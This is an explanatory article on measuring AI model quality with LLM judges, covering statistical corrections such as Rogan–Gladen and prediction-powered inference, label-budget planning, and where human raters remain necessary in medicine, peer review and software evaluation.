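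Each check needs enough bad replies to be informative. The shop's estimate of specificity, 0.60, came from only 40 bad replies, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.45 to 0.75. A recheck with 100 new replies, 20 of them bad, would give a range of about 0.4 to 0.8 if the judge again caught 60% of the bad ones. That could reveal a collapse in specificity, but it would easily miss a fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

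## How can a few human labels correct many automated scores?

The shop now has 200 replies that both people and the judge have graded. Suppose its assistant has since sent 10,000 more, and the judge passes 84% of them. With so many replies, the sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points. But the shop wants to know how often a person would pass a reply, and the 84% only measures how often the judge does.

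The gap between the two depends on how good the assistant is. If θ is the true share of good replies, the judge's expected pass rate is

pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

This judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. When 80% of replies are good, it passes 84%, and when 95% are good, it passes only about 92%. It therefore overrates a mediocre assistant and underrates an excellent one, and a 15-point improvement appears as about 8 points. The measured change in quality equals the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 0.55 here.

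A raw pass rate can therefore be badly misleading even when its margin of error is narrow. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For most true pass rates, the 95% confidence intervals around the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true value. Intervals corrected with 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time.

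### Two ways to correct the pass rate

That correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was first used to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled replies from the judge's score on the rest, so it doesn't need the sensitivity or the specificity. The judge passed 168 of the 200 labelled replies and people passed 160, so the judge's pass rate was 4 percentage points too high. Subtracting 4 points from the judge's 84% on the rest also gives 80%. The same subtraction works for scores out of five, which have no single sensitivity or specificity to estimate.

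The two answers match exactly only because the judge passed 84% of both sets of replies. If it had passed 86% of the 10,000, Rogan–Gladen would have given 83.6% and PPI 82%. Both methods turn out to be versions of one formula:

estimate = people's pass rate on the 200 + w × (judge's pass rate on the 10,000 − judge's pass rate on the 200)

The weight w sets how far the estimate moves when the judge's two pass rates differ. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, or 1.82. With a weight of 0, the estimate depends only on the human labels. Tuned PPI (PPI++) uses the weight that gives the smallest margin of error.

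| Method | Weight w | Estimate if the judge passes 84% | Estimate if it passes 86% | Approximate 95% margin, in points (at 84%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 80% | 80% | 5.5 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.64 | 80% | 81.3% | 4.5 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 80% | 82% | 4.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.82 | 80% | 83.6% | 7.5 |

The margins are 1.96 times the square root of

variance = θ(1 − θ)/m + w² × p(1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n) − 2w × J × θ(1 − θ)/m

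where m is the 200 labelled replies, n is the 10,000 others and p is the judge's pass rate. The first term is the uncertainty from the human labels alone. The second is noise that the judge adds, and the third is noise that the judge removes.

### Why a correction can be noisier than the labels alone

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a wider margin of error than an estimate from the shop's 200 human labels alone, even though it uses those labels plus 10,000 verdicts from the judge.

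If the shop drew both sets at random from the same replies, any difference between the judge's two pass rates is due to chance. If the 200 labeled replies happen to include a few too many that the judge passes, they probably also include slightly too many good ones, so the human pass rate should come down a little. In the calibration table, a reply that the judge passes is good 90% of the time (152 of 168), and one that it fails is good 25% of the time (8 of 32). Each surplus pass therefore brings about 0.65 surplus good replies, and the best weight is close to 0.65. (It is 0.64 because 10,000 replies still leave a little sampling error.) Rogan–Gladen subtracts 1.82 for each surplus pass, nearly three times too much.

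Rogan–Gladen's weight grows as the judge gets worse, because 1/J grows as J shrinks. The tuned weight instead falls towards 0, which brings the estimate back to the human labels. In large samples, tuned PPI therefore can't do worse than the labels alone, but plain PPI does whenever the best weight is below one half. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports two such cases. In a deforestation study with a poor predictor, plain PPI needed 40 labels to reach a conclusion that took 35 without it. In a protein study with only 1,000 unlabelled items, it needed 869 labels instead of 652.

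Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that tuned PPI has the smallest variance in large samples, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes pass-or-fail labels and a randomly chosen calibration set.

They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is nearly the whole scale. For samples of that size, the usual formula for human labels alone gives intervals only about 24 to 26 points wide, so tuned PPI probably gained nothing here. The judges were weak (J was between 0.14 and 0.46), and the guarantee that tuning does no harm applies only to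 large samples.

Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. With a very large number of judged replies, their condition simplifies to a squared correlation above one half between the judge's verdicts and people's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the squared correlation is

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

The shop's judge scores 0.36, which is too low to meet the condition. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, met it either, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that is easier to judge, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met the condition.

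### When the calibration set no longer matches

The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the labels are old. Suppose the shop improves its assistant from 80% to 90% good replies but keeps last month's calibration set. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the judge now passes 89.5% of replies.

| Method | Estimate | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 90% | 0 |
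| Plain PPI | 85.5% | −4.5 |
| Tuned PPI | 83.5% | −6.5 |
| Last month's human labels alone | 80% | −10 |

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is still 4 points, but the error depends on the mix of good and bad replies. Tuning makes this worse because it relies more on the old labels. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared five estimators in simulations. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when the mix differed between the two sets.

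A deployer can also create a mismatch by choosing which replies to label. Bad replies are scarce, so the shop might be tempted to have people label 100 replies that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. This spoils both corrections. Sensitivity now appears to be 0.78 and specificity 0.89, and Rogan–Gladen estimates that 108% of replies are good. Plain PPI gives 92%. The shop can still use these labels if it works out the share of good replies in each group and weights the groups by the judge's overall pass rate:

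0.84 × 0.905 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 80%

Rogan–Gladen does allow a team to include extra replies that *people* have called bad, because that doesn't change the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Lee and colleagues give a rule for the best split, which for this judge is about 70 bad replies and 130 good ones. This split reduces the margin only slightly, from 7.5 points to 7.0.

The questions behind the 10,000 replies can also differ from what customers will ask next month. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the scores separately for each type of question, then weights the types by how often they occur in use. If the assistant gets 85% of simple returns and 60% of ambiguous ones right, a test with equal numbers of each gives 72.5%. If nine in ten customers ask about simple returns, the assistant's accuracy in use is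 82.5%. Each type needs its own random sample of human labels, so this works best with a few broad types.

### Using one calibration set for several models

Because the Rogan–Gladen correction can use old labels, a team could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every model it tests. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can produce badly wrong estimates when the judge misses one model's errors more often than another's.

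The shop might test a second assistant that is also right 80% of the time but words its mistakes more convincingly. If the judge's specificity drops from 0.60 to 0.50, its pass rate rises from 84% to 86%. With the first assistant's calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an estimate of 83.6% for the second assistant. The judge's extra leniency adds 2 points to the pass rate, and dividing by J increases that error to 3.6 points. With a J of 0.2, the error would be 10 points.

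Fiedler found a real case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
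| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the calibration set made a wrong result much worse, and the resulting interval excludes even a tie. Tuned PPI got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly excludes the true value. Results with a second judge were similar. It is sensible to conclude that a judge this weak can't settle the comparison.

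Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a calibration set, but the lack of one is weak evidence that sharing is safe. On the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been zero, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

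The check has little statistical power with ordinary numbers of labels. If the shop labelled 200 replies from each of two assistants, the difference in J would have a margin of error of about 0.22. The check can also miss a problem, because J stays the same if sensitivity falls by 0.05 and specificity rises by 0.05. At 80% good replies, the shared correction would then be about 9 points too low. A deployer should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and label some replies from every version it tests.

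### Weak judges, uneven judges and rare failures

A judge can be good on some questions and misleading on others. The shop's judge might grade replies about deadlines well but tend to prefer the wrong replies about ambiguous returns. A single weight on the judge's verdicts for both kinds of question could end up near 0, because the useful and misleading verdicts cancel out. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a filter that finds where the predictions are informative and uses only those. The shop can do something similar by hand, using the judge for deadlines and human labels for ambiguous returns.

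With very few labels, accepting a small bias to reduce noise may be worthwhile. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

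None of this rescues the hospital's search for rare dangerous errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, using a judge and a small set of human labels. It converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the judge's "fail" verdicts:

limit for the judge = (1 − sensitivity) + J × limit on true failures

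If the hospital used a judge like the shop's, which wrongly fails 5% of good answers, a limit of 0.1% on true failures would become a limit of 5.055% on "fail" verdicts, and the hospital would have to distinguish a rate of 5.055% from 5%. Measuring the judge's false-alarm rate that precisely would take about 600,000 good answers with human labels, whereas the 3/n rule requires only about 3,000 clean cases.

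For less extreme limits, Feng and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge has to be for their test to beat human labels alone. They also ran a version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates. It did much better than any practical method, which suggests that much of a judge's potential benefit is lost in having to estimate its error rates.

### How many labels a judge can save

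In large samples with many judged replies, tuned PPI reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation. The shop's judge has a ρ² of 0.36. With tuned PPI, the shop's 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 309 labels would without the judge, which is roughly 35% fewer labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades gives good answers, then ρ² can't exceed one half. No unbiased method that labels a random sample can then save more than half of the human labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

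For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly fails 100 good ones. Then a "fail" verdict is right only half the time. The squared correlation is 0.44, so using the judge saves at most 44% of the labels. If bad replies and the judge's errors became rarer but stayed equal in number, this limit would approach 50% but never reach it. If the judge's 100 errors were all missed bad replies instead, it would pass every reply and save no labels.

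The limit matters most for new models that are better than any available judge. Deployers, however, often use a cheap model to answer customers and a stronger one to grade it. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, the proof shows that adding the judge's scores can make each human label worth up to four labels used alone. The shop's judge made 24 errors on 200 replies and the assistant made 40, so the ceiling is 3.3. The judge's scores actually make each label worth only about 1.5, so a high ceiling doesn't guarantee a large gain.

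Dorner and colleagues found the same in practice. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, the best possible gain was below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. These models are no longer current, but the proof doesn't depend on their age. The limit is higher when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example because the judge has the order record.

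A judge that doesn't improve also saves fewer labels as the assistant gets better. If 95% of the shop's replies were good, the same judge would save 20% of the labels instead of 36%.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that a judge's agreement with people is a poor measure of its bias. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of replies, its average score can still be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The shop's judge agrees on 88%, so its pass rate could be up to 12 points too high or too low. It was only 4 points too high because the judge failed 8 good replies, which partly offset the 16 bad replies it passed. If all 24 errors had been bad replies that it passed, its pass rate would have been 92%.

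The judge's bias can also differ between assistants. If it agrees with people on 88% of replies from each of two assistants, its raw scores can rank them reliably only if their true pass rates are more than 24 points apart. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. If 95% of replies are good, a judge that passes 95% of them at random agrees with people about 90% of the time and has no bias, but its scores don't help distinguish good replies from bad ones.

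### Choosing a metric for comparing two versions

When the shop compares two versions of its assistant, it should give both the same questions and look at the difference in their scores on each one. Some questions are hard for both versions. A judge whose scores reflect only how hard each question is will seem well correlated with human ratings on each version separately, but it won't help the shop decide which version is better.

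Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this to choose between metrics. For each question, they take the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores. The squared correlation between these differences approximates the share of human labels that the metric saves when comparing the two systems. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the average of this squared correlation over every pair of systems. A ratio of 0.4 means that PPI with this metric needs about 40% fewer labelled items for the same precision.

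Here are invented results for 200 questions that the shop gave to an old and a new version.

| | Judge: new version better | Judge: no difference | Judge: old version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: new version better | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| People: no difference | 8 | 140 | 8 |
| People: old version better | 1 | 6 | 7 |

People prefer the new version on 30 questions and the old one on 14, so the new version leads by 8 points. When each preference is scored as +1, 0 or −1, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's is 0.22. Using the judge would therefore reduce the human labels needed by about 22%, compared with 36% when the shop measured a single version. If the judge graded 10,000 more questions, the margin of error on the lead would shrink from 6.4 points to 5.7.

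Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, with human scores for every translation. In each trial they used only 20 to 200 of these scores, plus metric scores for 800 other items, and checked the result against the full set of human scores. With GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, intervals from metric scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. PPI intervals using the same metric contained it close to the intended 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. Even BLEU, an older metric based on word matching, narrowed the intervals a little, while MetricX, a learned metric, narrowed them much more.

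The tests also support giving both systems the same inputs. With PPI, using different inputs for each system raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. The saving ratio separated metrics more clearly than the existing measures did, and its rankings changed less when Gao and colleagues used fewer inputs.

A metric that consistently preferred the worse translation could still get a high ratio, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. PPI could make good use of that metric, but anyone who used it without human labels would pick the wrong system. Gao and colleagues tested only translation, so a deployer should calculate the ratio on its own labels.

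They also found that the standard PPI test could report too many false differences when there were few labels. One reason is that it estimates the weight and the margin from those same labels. They suggest a permutation test as a safer choice for small samples. It compares the result with what random swaps of the two systems would produce.

### Choosing the number of labels

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for the number of labels a study needs when it uses tuned PPI. A deployer can apply them in a fairly short procedure.

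1. **Decide how precise the answer has to be.** The shop might want its pass rate to within 3 points, because a smaller error wouldn't change its decision to release.

2. **Work out the number without a judge.** For a 95% margin of d, this is 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / d². With a pass rate of about 80% and a margin of 0.03, the shop needs 683 labels.

3. **Estimate the judge's saving from a random pilot.** The shop can use its existing 200 labels if they came from the current assistant. They give ρ² = 0.36, and multiplying 683 by 1 − 0.36 leaves about 440. The full formula, which allows for having 10,000 judged replies and not an unlimited number, gives 448.

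4. **Plan for a worse judge than the pilot suggests.** The shop's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, which puts the saving between about 23% and 51%. At the low end it needs about 530 labels. The 200 it already has count towards the total, so it should budget for another 330.

5. **Don't pay for more judge verdicts than necessary.** With 200 labels, tuned PPI has a margin of 4.6 points with 1,000 judged replies, 4.5 with 10,000 and 4.4 with an unlimited number. Past the first thousand or so, money is better spent on labels.

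6. **For a comparison, plan around the differences.** Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lead. With the figures in the invented comparison, it needs 671 questions without the judge and about 530 with it. People have to label both replies to each question, so this is over 1,000 labels.

7. **Draw the labels at random and fix the number in advance.** Stopping as soon as the new version looks better would make lucky results more common. If the shop wants a separate figure for expensive items, it has to repeat the calculation for that group.

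If the pilot shows a saving of only about 10%, the shop should consider using the human labels alone for this estimate, because building and maintaining a judge also takes people's time.

These calculations treat the human labels as correct, even though raters often disagree. They also correct only the average, so the shop would know that about 80% of its 10,000 replies were good but not which ones. For the hospital's most serious errors, the number of labels should come from the 3/n rule, because a margin of 3 points is too wide for a failure that must happen less than once in 1,000 answers.

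## Where do human raters remain necessary?

Human labels are usually the most expensive part of an evaluation, so a deployer will want to know which of them an LLM could supply instead. That depends on which of four jobs the rater is doing, because a model that can do one may be no use for another.

| Job | Does it need a person? | Which person |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as good | Yes, though an LLM can draft the criteria | Whoever owns the policy, with advice from users and experts |
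| Supplying reference labels | Usually, but much less where there is a right answer to check against | Trained raters for plain criteria, experts for specialist ones |
| Catching errors the judge cannot see | Yes | Experts for gaps in the models' knowledge, users for facts outside the conversation |
| Taking responsibility for a release | Yes, however good the judge is | A manager with the power to stop it |

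### Deciding what counts as good

An LLM can write a plausible list of criteria for a returns assistant, but it can't determine whether the shop would rather lose $40 on a doubtful refund or lose the customer. The returns manager has to make that choice because it concerns the shop's money, and will have to make it again as new kinds of reply turn up, because of criteria drift.

The manager also has to decide how strict the evaluation should be. Otherwise the deployer gets the default standard of whichever model it uses, and those defaults vary widely. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four LLMs review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The most lenient model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and the harshest did so for all of them. Published papers can still be bad, so we can't say which model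 was closer to the truth.

Experts can advise on what matters, though they won't always agree. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or not worth making. (Kappa was about 0.3 for both, but it understates agreement on correctness, because nearly all the criticisms were correct.) If the hospital's specialists disagree about how much an omission matters, someone with authority has to decide and write the decision into the rubric.

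### Supplying reference labels

The best overview of how well LLM judges match experts comes from medicine. Li and colleagues' scoping review of 49 healthcare studies found that agreement depended heavily on the task. It was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, such as checking that a clinical note is complete, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Because the studies used different statistics, only the broad pattern is meaningful. A second review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), also found that alignment with experts varied substantially between tasks, and reported it as moderate to strong.

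Physicians also disagree on the hard tasks. On HealthBench, judges' agreement with physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a panel of LLMs had an agreement score of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. If two doctors often disagree, one doctor's label is a weak reference, so these scores don't show that the judge is as good as a doctor or can replace one. The hospital needs more human labels on these questions, with discussion of the differences.

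Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human validators, and the other 36 had a median of three experts. Li and colleagues suggest adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than 0.05, and reporting how well the experts agree with each other before comparing the judge with them. For uses that directly inform care, they want subspecialists from several institutions.

An automatic judge's reliability seems to depend as much on whether it has an answer key as on the subject. In *LegalScope* (2026), automatic and human scores had a correlation of 0.91 on public exam questions with reference answers, but 0.31 on real cases scored by two lawyers. Averaging the scores for each model raised the real-case correlation to 0.70, so the automatic scores could roughly rank models but were a poor guide to which answers were good. The real-case test covered 280 answers but only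 ten prompts. Many of the bad answers cited plausible rules in fluent prose, then relied on a rule that was too broad or on facts that weren't in the record.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives a similar impression. The researchers planted errors in scientific papers and had a panel of LLMs decide whether each review had found them. The panel had a list of the errors, which made its job easy. On one astrophysics paper, it agreed with a human annotator on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, it counted an error as found when the annotator did not. A second panel, which looked for false complaints in the reviews and had no such list, was less reliable.

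The shop can therefore use code to produce nearly all the labels for its deadline criterion and have someone spot-check them. Trained staff can label replies for directness. The hospital's dosing criterion needs pharmacists, and an LLM judge no better than the model it grades can at most halve the number of labels they need to provide.

### Errors that the judge cannot see

A judge can't penalise a mistake it can't detect. If it was trained on much the same text as the assistant, it will tend to have the same gaps and accept the assistant's wrong answers. Li and colleagues call this the shared ignorance problem, and expect it to be worst for rare diseases and for patients who are under-represented in the training data. Of the 49 studies, 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges.

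Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and 30 of those are wrong because of a guideline that neither the assistant nor the judge has learned. The judge passes those 30 and catches 80% of the other 70, or 56. It therefore passes 44 of the 100 wrong answers, and its specificity is 0.56. If the hospital takes its reference labels from a third LLM with the same gap to save money, that model will label those 30 answers correct, and the judge's specificity will appear to be 56/70, or 0.80. Collecting ten times as many labels from that model would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

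Good evidence shows that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong options at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

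Models share some errors because certain questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a self-published analysis of 27,842 test items, found a median agreement between models of 0.50 after correcting for chance. Once the analysis accounted for each item's difficulty, the typical remaining correlation was about zero, which is a reason not to blame all shared errors on shared training. This doesn't help the hospital much, because an error that every judge misses on a hard case still reaches the patient. The study also weakens the standard advice to choose a judge from another developer, since the groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them. The advice is still sensible and easy to follow, but a judge from another developer doesn't replace a specialist.

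The judge can't detect other errors because it lacks the facts. For example, a discharge summary can read well but omit a critical lab result that is still pending. None of the 49 healthcare studies checked whether the judge had, or properly used, information about the individual patient. Giving the judge the record fixes part of this, but some facts aren't in any record. For example, only the customer can report that a refund marked as sent in the shop's system never arrived.

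### Two studies of peer review that seem to disagree

Reviewing a scientific paper is similar to grading a long clinical answer, since both require expertise and have no answer key. Two studies from late 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether LLMs can review papers.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller et al., 2026) compared reviews by up to eight LLMs from different model families with the human reviews and decisions on record for 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single LLM's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human reviewer's did. But eight LLMs together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

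*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found AI reviews better than human ones on every measure it used. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive comments on draft papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the results. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time, according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026). Three former journal editors, who didn't know that an AI had written one review in each pair, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Incorrect claims were also about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

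| | King and Worthington | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One AI review against one paid expert's review | Up to eight LLM reviewers against the conference's reviewers |
| Papers | 124 drafts from many fields, with 134 human reviews | 1,404 submissions in machine learning |
| Yardstick | Which review is better | Human scores, criticisms and decisions |
| Judges | GPT-5.5, and three former editors for ten pairs | The people who reviewed the papers at the time |
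| What the yardstick can miss | Faults in a review that reads well | Valid criticisms that only an LLM made |

These results conflict less than they seem to. King and Worthington compared single reviews, and Wei and colleagues also found LLMs competitive on that comparison, but found that each additional LLM added little. As with reworded versions of a test case, n reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. For eight LLMs to be worth 2.4 to 3.0 people, r has to be between about 0.24 and 0.33. With r in that range, a hundred LLMs would be worth only three or four people. This calculation treats human errors as independent, but they are slightly correlated. Wei and colleagues found that LLMs' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, so the true r for LLMs is probably a bit higher.

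Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when the LLMs read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models and pointing out missed weaknesses, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores. They also tested nine LLMs as the final decision-maker. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read LLM reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because the people who made the conference's decisions had read those same human reviews.

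The 33% to 47% of missed weaknesses should be compared with how much human reviewers miss. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, one human reviewer raised only 26% of another's criticisms, and one AI reviewer raised 27%. If eight people each found 26% independently, together they would miss only about 9%, but the actual figure would be higher because real reviewers tend to find the same obvious faults. This measure also doesn't count flaws that an LLM found but no human reviewer noticed. About a quarter of the AI criticisms that Kim, Yoon and colleagues examined had no human counterpart, and scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

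The weak point of King and Worthington's study is its judges. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, and that editors who haven't read a paper closely can't tell how deep a review of it goes. Style may also affect AI judgments, since *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper, found that having an LLM rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. King and Worthington anticipated some of these problems. When they rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style, the AI reviews kept their lead. When GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. Still, most of the evidence comes from one model's judgments, and the editors' 30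 judgments cover reviews of only ten papers.

The scientists recruited by Kim, Yoon and colleagues were probably better judges, because they knew the subfield and rated each criticism separately. They found that 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the reviewer they rated best on each paper. But GPT-5.2 was wrong more often: 86% of its criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of that reviewer's. This seems to conflict with King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews contain fewer incorrect claims. The two studies differed in their models, fields and methods of checking, so a deployer shouldn't assume that either result will hold for its own use.

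Kim, Yoon and colleagues also found that 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the AI reviewers made about four criticisms per paper and the people about nine, and longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. The direction of the difference agrees with Wei and colleagues' findings. Replacing one person on a panel with an LLM loses little variety, but replacing all of them loses a lot. The hospital could reasonably have an LLM and two specialists look for faults in its assistant's answers. When the hospital evaluates the LLM judge itself, people should still provide all the labels, because the aim is to find where the models go wrong.

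### Executive decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) tests advice on business decisions in Europe, such as a German personnel matter that has to go through the works council. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 tasks from cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. An answer counted as a solution if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric and covered at least 60% of the checklist.

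The best of six models, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. Human experts answered 33 of the tasks and solved 92.4% of those, and graders preferred the experts' answers to every model's answer 74% of the time.

The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The people who wrote the 33 answers had also written the tasks and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten each task, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model met at most 60% of the checklist, so the checklists favour points that LLMs tend to miss. The models also had no tools or background documents. On the general rubric, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14, although over different sets of tasks. A fairer test would use answers from experts who had never seen the checklist.

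When two experts ranked the same answers, their Kendall correlation was 0.34, which means they put about 67% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Rankings based on the checklist agreed better, at 0.43, or about 72% of pairs. Despite this disagreement, 100 tasks were typically enough to rank the models with high confidence. Arnal and colleagues spent more than 4,000 hours on grading, but an organisation that only wants to choose between models could spend a fraction of that. It would do well to use some of the time it saves to write specific checklists.

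### Code and the people who maintain it

Automated evaluation depends on people to write good tests even in programming, where human raters seem easiest to replace because a computer can run a program and test what it does. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that a model solves by writing a fix that passes the project's tests. Software developers screened the problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A test can do this by, for example, requiring a function name that isn't in the problem description.

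A code change may also pass every test and still duplicate existing code or be too tangled for the next developer to alter safely. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The maintainer decides what goes into the project and has to work with it afterwards.

People still do the first two jobs here, though far less often than in the hospital. Someone has to decide what the software should do and check that the tests require exactly that. The tests can then supply thousands of labels with almost no extra effort. A maintainer has to judge questions that tests can't settle, such as whether a change is worth having. An ordinary programmer who doesn't know the project is a poor substitute.

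### Where people are the weaker raters

People get tired, and expert grading is slow. Grading six answers to one EuroExec task took about five hours. Kim, Yoon and colleagues point out that reviewers short of time often skip work such as inspecting code or checking a paper against earlier research, which a model can do every time.

People are also inconsistent. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Wei and colleagues judged LLMs against similar conference reviews and decisions, so some of the LLMs' apparent errors may be errors in those reviews and decisions.

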